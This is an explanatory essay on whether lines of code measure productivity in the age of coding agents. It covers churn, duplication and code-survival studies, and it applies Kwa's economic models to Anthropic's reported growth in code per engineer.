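Suppose a developer adds 1,000 lines on 1 March. Over the next two weeks she replaces 300 of them with 300 new ones and deletes 200 lines of older code.

| Count on 15 March | Calculation | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Gross lines added | 1,000 + 300 | 1,300 |
| Net growth | 1,300 − 300 − 200 | 800 |
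| Churn | 300 replaced | 300 |
| Surviving lines from 1 March | 1,000 − 300 | 700 |

Fixing her mistakes raised her gross count by 30%. If she had got everything right the first time, the count would have been 1,000 and the finished program would have been the same length.

Developers get little credit for removing duplicated code when productivity is measured by lines added. Suppose three files each contain the same 40-line function for calculating sales tax. When the tax rules change, someone has to correct all three copies, and a missed copy will charge some customers the wrong amount. If a developer keeps one copy, deletes the other two and adds two lines so that those files can use the remaining one, she makes the next change easier and removes a likely source of errors. She has added only two lines, while a colleague who pastes the function into a fourth file has added 40. Deleting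 a copy that is no longer in use adds none.

### GitClear's figures on churn and duplication

The best-known data on churn and duplication come from GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. GitClear (2024) examined 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. Its software sorts changes into categories such as added, updated, deleted, copied and moved, and ignores blank lines and the same code committed on several branches. According to DevClass, about two-thirds of the data came from companies that agreed to share it anonymously, and the rest came from open-source projects. GitClear found that churn within two weeks was rising as AI assistants spread.

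GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines. According to GitClear's *Canonical List of Data-Backed AI Developer Productivity and Code Quality Research*, copied lines rose from 8% of changes to 18%, while moved lines fell from 25% to under 10%. GitClear treats moved lines as a sign that developers are reorganising code for reuse, but the share can fall even if they reorganise just as much. If developers move 25 of the 100 lines they change, and AI raises the total to 250 while they still move 25, the share drops from 25% to 10%.

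GitClear's newest data cover 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplication rose by 81%, moved code fell by 70%, and changes to code more than a year old fell by 74%. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication was growing more slowly than before.

These reports compare one year with another, so they can't show how much of the change AI caused. The studies by He and Agarwal had comparison groups, and neither found a clear rise in duplication. Mao and colleagues found less duplication in files developers had labelled as AI-written. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of duplication. GitClear's latest report counts any repeat of five or more meaningful lines, whereas SonarQube usually needs at least 10 statements or 100 tokens. An assistant that often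 repeats six-line blocks would raise GitClear's figure and leave SonarQube's unchanged.

GitClear also compared developers directly in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026), using records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code covering 2,172 developer-weeks. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users. The regular users also produced about four times as much as non-users by GitClear's measures, but only about 25% more than they had a year earlier. Most of the gap in output therefore seems to reflect who uses AI heavily, such as senior engineers and people at start-ups. The gap in churn could have the same cause, and Harding cautions that churn isn't simply bad code. A developer might rewrite a rough draft to improve it, or because a customer changed their mind.

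### How long agents' code lasts

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether developers change AI-written code sooner than human-written code, as they would if it were disposable. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects, observing each line for at least five months and giving each pull request equal weight.

| Source of the pull request | Lines later modified or deleted |
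|---|---|
| People | 34.5% |
| Agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot and Codex | 24.1% |
| Devin, an agent that works alone | 38.0% |

Within the same projects, code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code, while Devin's code showed no clear difference from human code. The share of Devin's lines that developers modified falls from 38.0% to 23.6% when every line counts equally, because one pull request contained 41.6% of all Devin's lines.

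A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysed code from the same pull requests in 88 ways. The analyses almost never found that supervised agents' code was shorter-lived. For Devin, the result depended on the statistical method. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across projects found that developers changed Devin's code sooner. Only 3 did after allowing for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in the same project.

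Survival isn't proof of value either. An option that no customer uses may last for years because nobody has a reason to touch it.

### Measuring needless code

Since neither churn nor survival identifies unnecessary code, some researchers have tried to measure it directly. *If coding is solved, what now?* (Sebastian, 2026) describes several attempts for the software company Earendil. A language model asked to rate code from 1 to 10 gave nearly random scores. Asking it to choose between two programs also worked poorly, because some models change their preference when the programs are renamed. Experienced engineers judge better, but they disagree with one another and can't read enough code for a large benchmark.

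Two automatic scores come from a benchmark called SlopCodeBench. The first, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known patterns of wordy code. The second, erosion, measures how much of a program sits in a few complicated functions. It gives each function a mass:

mass = c × √n

Here n is the number of lines and c is the function's cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions where c is above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 3 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 0.63.

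| Average score | Established projects | Agents' benchmark code |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Erosion | 0.31 | 0.68 |

Agents' code scored about twice as high on both measures, though benchmark exercises differ from established projects. The scores also miss some waste, such as the unused `skip_missing` option in the earlier exam-score function, which is neither duplicated nor complicated. A developer can also improve the erosion score by splitting one large function into several small ones, which doesn't remove any code or make any of it unnecessary.

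GitClear's latest report counts code that suppresses errors instead of dealing with their cause. LeadDev reports a 47% increase in such code. But some of these checks are necessary, and Harding says maintainers have to work out which ones.

Sebastian found that the change in line count was a surprisingly good indicator of sloppiness, with larger increases suggesting sloppier code. By Goodhart's law, this measure would stop working if developers or models began aiming for a low count.

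### Can agents cope with the complexity?

One reply to these concerns is that complicated code matters less when an agent can easily read and repair it. He et al. acknowledge that complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may not suit AI-written code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) argues, however, that AI tools also need good code to work safely and effectively.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, reported in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. The agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from their own earlier changes. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes.

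The main problem was broken code. In two-thirds of cases, the agents' earlier changes failed tests from previous tasks. When their code passed all those tests and had not already solved the next task, the agents did about as well as with the developers' code (a difference of +2.7 points, 95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

This partly supports the reply, since agents' working code was no harder for agents to build on. But the median project had only 1,744 lines of Python, and three tasks leave little time for complexity to build up. Pan and colleagues also measured whether agents succeeded, not whether repairs took less work with agents than they would for a person working on simpler code.

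## Anthropic's code per engineer, and what can be inferred from it

Chen and Stratton found that firms wrote 30% to 44% more lines of code after adopting agents. Anthropic reports a far larger rise, with its engineers contributing over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean each engineer now gets 45 times as much done, and Anthropic has warned that an earlier, smaller figure overstates the gain in productivity. Still, Thomas Kwa of METR has shown how to estimate the growth in people's total output from the growth in their code, under a few stated assumptions. His method works much better for the earlier figures than for the latest one.

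### From 2.5 times to 45 times

| Quarter | Code per person per day, relative to the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | over 45 |

The first three figures come from the data behind Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, which gives the 8 in its text. Kwa cites the other two. The last comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing.

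According to the essay, lines merged per engineer per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the multiple grew by a factor of about 1.8 per quarter. At that pace it would have reached 14 in the third quarter. The reported figure is more than three times that, so either the agents' output jumped or Anthropic changed what it was counting.

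### Is the last figure the same count?

The essay counts lines merged per engineer per day, while the filing, as quoted in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), uses the average daily volume of code "contributed" to the codebase per engineer. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, points out that the filing does not define a contribution. If the filing's measure includes scripts and experiments that the essay's left out, some of the jump comes from the broader definition.

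Generated files probably inflate both figures, but they can't explain much of the increase unless Anthropic credits Claude with files that its agents' tools produced. If Claude's share was about 80% in the second quarter and 90% in the third, the lines credited to Claude rose from 6.4 to 40.5 times the total for 2024, while all other lines rose only from 1.6 to 4.5 times that total.

The multiple also depends on who is counted in the denominator. Kwa reports that Anthropic's chart divides the code by "active contributors", meaning everyone who has authored any code in the past twelve months. If 100 engineers each merge 800 lines a day and 100 people in other jobs each merge 20, the average is 410 lines per contributor. Dividing the same 82,000 lines by the 100 engineers alone gives 820. Few people outside engineering would have been writing code in 2024, so the baseline would barely change.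 Switching from contributors to engineers could therefore double the multiple with no change in the amount of code. The filing refers to engineers, but that doesn't establish which denominator it used. The essay also refers to engineers, and its chart counts contributors.

Kwa thinks it unlikely that code per engineer rose because people who rarely code dropped out of the denominator. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) also found that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so the increase doesn't come only from hiring more productive people.

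Anthropic is also inconsistent about the baseline for its eightfold figure. The essay's introduction compares the second quarter with 2021 to 2025, while a later passage compares it with 2024. Kwa uses 2021 to 2024. Output was flat until the end of 2024, so the last two baselines are equivalent, but including 2025 would raise the baseline. Suppose engineers averaged 1 unit of code a day through 2024 and 1.6 in 2025. The five-year average is 1.12 if every year counts equally, and eight times that is about nine times the 2024 level. If half of all the engineers' working days fell in 2025 because the company had grown, the average would be 1.3, and eight times that is more than ten times the 2024 level.

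The essay attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa notes that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors. The median engineer's output may have grown much less. Among the GitHub developers Demirer and colleagues studied, the average number of lines changed was at least 16 times the median.

### Anthropic's other measures

Anthropic calls its eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Its other figures are much lower, though they measure different things.

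| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per engineer per day | January 2026 | 1.67 times an earlier level |
| Employees' estimates of their own output | March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
| Overall pace of AI progress | April 2026 | "well short of" a sustained doubling |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | August 2026 | 26% |

The rise in pull requests that Anthropic announced with its Claude Code dashboard came at about the time lines per person had reached 2.5 times the old level. If both figures had the same baseline, the average pull request was about 1.5 times as long as before. Either each pull request contained more work or the code was wordier.

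In the March survey, 130 employees on research teams estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, than they would have without any AI. The question was limited to the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work that only AI made easy enough to be worth doing. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat below 4, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, as participants in METR's first trial did.

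The comparison with a doubling comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. According to Kwa, Anthropic wrote there that the acceleration was concentrated in carrying out engineering work, and was smaller in research judgement. A company's progress also depends on its computing power, so its researchers could get twice as much done without doubling the pace of progress.

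By November, Anthropic expected a larger effect. Europa Press reports that the company said in its amended filing that it could "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, not current ones.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude took part in more than 90% of the work. The share Claude led had been 0% in February, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026).

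This share can't be converted directly into a gain in speed either. If the 26% no longer took any human time and nothing else changed, people would finish the same work 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise the work Claude leads, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work.

Some of the essay's best evidence is independent of how much code was written. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The drop in errors shows that the fixes worked, however many lines they took. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the job. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened, so the four years do not represent time saved.

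### The case for counting lines

In *Conceptual integrity and counting lines of code*, Willison (2026) defends line counts as a measure of productivity. He says that before agents, an engineer typically finished 50 or 60 lines of production code a day, and 200 was an incredibly good day. An engineer who now finishes 1,000 debugged lines a day is therefore much more productive, as long as the code is equally well tested and easy to maintain.

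This is a good argument because the gap is too large for wordiness alone to explain. Even if the agent used three times as many lines as Willison would have, 1,000 lines would equal about 330 of his own, or roughly six normal days' work. His condition that the code be debugged and maintainable also excludes much of the junk that a raw count would include.

Anthropic has some evidence that its code meets the condition. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The company defined good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on, so unnecessary code could still count as good.

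It is harder to believe that people can keep up with 45 times as much code. An engineer who used to write 50 to 60 lines a day would now produce 2,250 to 2,700. Reviewing them at 400 lines an hour would take about six hours a day. Willison says he can produce code a hundred times faster than before but doesn't have the "cognitive capacity" to stay on top of a hundred times as much.

Wilmers and colleagues identify human attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic, where by August agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The company now has Claude check every proposed change to the codebase before it is merged. In a test on old code, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, leaving the rest for people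 to find.

A single large project could also distort an average. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long. If a company with 1,000 engineers merged a project of that size during a quarter with 65 working days, its daily average would rise by 200 lines per engineer, more than three times the daily output Willison considers normal. There is no sign that Anthropic's figure includes the proof, but a few very large projects could explain a sudden jump.

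In a February 2026 note, METR tested more directly whether lines of code track work. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. For one staff member, METR compared these estimates with the number of lines the person committed each day in January, counting additions and deletions. The line count explained about 46% of the day-to-day variation in estimated work. Adding the number of issues raised this by only 1.4 percentage points.

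So for one person over one month, days with more code tended to be days with more work, which is roughly what we'd expect if lines of code work for rough comparisons. But the model that estimated the times had access to the code. METR told it to consider the complexity of the changes as well as their quantity, but longer code may still have raised its estimates, which would make the match look better than it is.

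METR also divided the estimated time the work would have taken without AI by the time its staff actually spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain, because people choose tasks that suit AI and take on some they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests by one person, work that would not have happened without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The person with the highest ratio usually had more than two agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5. Running several agents at once makes it easy to produce more code, but the additional tasks may be less valuable.

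### Eight times the code, 2.8 times the output

Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold figure to ask how much more its researchers were getting done in total. He measures this as uplift, where an uplift of 2 means AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything twice as fast.

Researchers also have to plan experiments, interpret results, write and talk to colleagues. Kwa's simplest model combines code and other work using the Cobb-Douglas equation, which economists often use for output that needs more than one input:

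Y = C^β × O^(1−β)

Y is the value of everything a researcher produces, C is the amount of code, O is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code by M and the amount of other work stays the same, the uplift U is

U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the middle of the answers people gave him. The uplift is then the square root of M, which is 2.83 when M is 8. Each doubling of code raises total output by only 41%, because extra code is worth less when the amount of other work hasn't grown.

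This is higher than the simple speed-up formula in the section on AI shares allows. If coding is half the job, that formula gives at most a twofold gain, even when coding takes no time. It assumes that people do the same job as before, with the same amount of code. Kwa's model lets them change the mix of coding and other work. For example, a researcher might run ten variations of an experiment because they are now easy to program, where before she would have thought hard about which one to choose.

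The answer depends heavily on β, which Kwa says he is very unsure about.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Uplift when M = 8 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 |
| 33% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 75% | 4.8 |

Kwa concludes that the uplift at Anthropic is probably above 2. In this model, that is true only if researchers spent more than a third of their time coding. Jones put coding at only 25% of the cost of software in general, though his data are not about AI researchers.

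The model also assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. In March, when lines per person were 5.8 times the old level, Kwa's method gives an uplift of 2.4, but the median employee surveyed estimated 4. Help with other work might explain part of this gap, but to close all of it, AI would have to make that work about 2.8 times as productive. It seems more likely that the employees' estimates were also too high.

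### Why the elasticity hardly matters at eight

Cobb-Douglas is a special case in which σ, the elasticity of substitution from Demirer and colleagues' model, equals one. Here it measures how easily code can replace other work. Nobody knows the right value for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation for a range of values using two general equations:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

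Here g is the speed-up per hour of coding. It can differ from M because people may change how much time they spend on code. If a researcher writes code eight times as fast but spends half as long on it, g is 8 and M is only 4. Anthropic's data give M, so we have to solve the two equations together to find g and U. (At σ = 1 the first equation would involve dividing by zero, and the uplift is M^β, as before.)

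If σ = 2 and β = 0.5, the first equation becomes U = 0.5g + 0.5, and the second becomes M = g²/U. When M is 8, g = 4.83 and U = 2.91. Kwa's results for other values are similar.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

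The rows describe very different workplaces, but the uplift hardly changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When σ is higher, a given speed-up in coding is worth more, because code can replace other work. But people also respond by spending more time on code, so a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

Kwa shows when the cancellation is exact. For values of σ near one, the change in uplift compared with the Cobb-Douglas answer is approximately

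change in ln U ≈ β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ−1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The squared term comes from the greater value of a given speed-up, and the term subtracted from it comes from the smaller speed-up needed. They are equal when ln M is 2, which means M is about 7.4. Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be very close to that.

For this reason Kwa prefers to start from the amount of code rather than how fast people write it. If we knew only that coding had become eight times as fast per hour, we would estimate an uplift of 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2. Knowing that the amount of code has grown eightfold narrows the range to 2.75 to 2.91.

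The equations also rule out some values of σ. At σ = 0, the eightfold rise would be impossible, because the other half of researchers' work would limit them to using at most twice as much code as before. At σ = 0.3, researchers would have to code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausible. He therefore takes σ to be at least 0.5.

### At 45 times, the cancellation fails

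Kwa wrote his essay before Anthropic published the figure of 45. The table applies his equations to all four quarters, with β still at 0.5. Only the row for M = 8 contains results he published.

| Code multiple (M) | Uplift if σ = 0.5 | Uplift if σ = 1 | Uplift if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 1.45 |
| 5.8 | 2.48 | 2.41 | 2.34 |
| 8 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 45 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 12.2 |

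At the three lower multiples, the uplift doesn't depend much on σ. At a multiple of 45, it could be anywhere from about 4 to 12. By Kwa's approximation, the uplift is about 40 times as sensitive to σ at 45 as at 8.

Data on how engineers spend their time would narrow the range. When M is 45, engineers would spend 4% of their time coding if σ were 0.5, half if it were 1, and 96% if it were 2. Kwa thought it reasonable to assume that Anthropic's staff still spent more than 17% of their time on code. If that was true in the third quarter, σ would have to be above about 0.68 and the uplift at least 4.8. But engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code themselves, so anyone collecting the data would first have to decide whether that counts as coding.

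An uplift that large would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view of its progress. Kwa cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt that, when computing power doesn't change, an uplift of U speeds up AI research overall by a factor of roughly U^0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then gives a speed-up of 1.77, which fits the system card's statement that progress had not doubled. For the third quarter, the same formula gives a speed-up between 2.0 and 4.0.

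Yet in November, Anthropic still described dramatically accelerated progress as something it could reach soon with future models. If its threshold was still a doubling, the uplift must have been below about 3.5. With σ at 1, useful code would then have grown by a factor of 12 at most, little more than a quarter of the reported factor of 45. This is a reason to doubt that the reported figure covers the same kind of code as the 2024 baseline, although Greenblatt's formula is a rough estimate and a single quarter might not count as a sustained doubling.

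### Longer code for the same work

Kwa's equations treat every line as equivalent to a line written before 2025. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold rise in lines is only a fourfold rise in useful code, and the uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.0. Kwa roughly estimates from METR's first trial that AI made code 1.83 times as long, which gives almost the same uplift.

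Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of two. Most of the company's code was probably already AI-written when output reached 2.5 times the old level, so the later rise to 8 times can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with longer AI code. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that AI-written code didn't get much longer in the meantime because of changes in the models or how people used them. Kwa also points out that people with very fast agents may stop reading the code, which could let it grow.

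Anthropic could check this by having a model shorten samples of its code from 2024 and 2026 as much as possible without changing what the code does, then comparing how much each sample shrinks.

### Barely useful code

Code can also be concise but have little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a chart of the dependencies among all the tasks in a project, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for a single check. People would rarely have written such things by hand.

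His model already allows for some of this. When σ is 1, an extra line of code is worth about 35% as much as it was before AI if M is 8, and 15% if M is 45. Dividing M by a further factor for low-value code could therefore count the same problem twice, unless people write more such code than the model predicts.

Kwa also tried splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with AI speeding up the low-stakes part much more. In one version, researchers had spent half their coding time on each kind, and AI made low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast to write and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift in that version was 2.49, and it ranged from 2.33 to 2.66 over the splits he considers plausible. After he also allowed for code being 1.83 times as long, the range fell to 1.84 to 2.08.

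Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one measure. Rush argues that if AI-written code is 1.5 times as long and about half of what remains has very little value, the true increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. The square root of that is 1.6, while Kwa's central estimate of uplift is about 2.5, so they disagree mostly about how much of the eightfold rise to discount.

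### Time spent coding for its own sake

Kwa's inference also assumes that people divide their time sensibly between code and other work. He rules out a σ of zero because nobody sensible would write eight times as much code if they could use only twice as much. But people may write the extra code anyway because agents are fun to use or because their employer encourages it. If σ were zero, the uplift could not exceed 2, no matter how much code they produced.

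Smaller misjudgements can also mislead. Suppose σ is 1 and AI makes coding 10 times as fast. Researchers who sensibly keep spending half their time on code will write 10 times as much code, for an uplift of 3.2. Now suppose they enjoy coding so much that they spend 80% of their time on it.

| | Half their time on code | 80% of their time on code |
|---|---|---|
| Code, compared with before AI | 10 times | 16 times |
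| Other work, compared with before AI | 1 | 0.4 |
| True uplift | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Uplift estimated as the square root of M | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The estimate goes up because the enthusiasts produce more code, even though they produce less value. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas the effect of wordy code should stay closer to a constant factor.

Anthropic says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes only one reason to overproduce. Records of how people spend their time would not reveal overproduction, because Kwa's equations assume that people choose the best split. Applying them to the enthusiasts' 80% would give a σ of about 1.6 and an uplift of 4.6, even further from the true uplift of 2.5.
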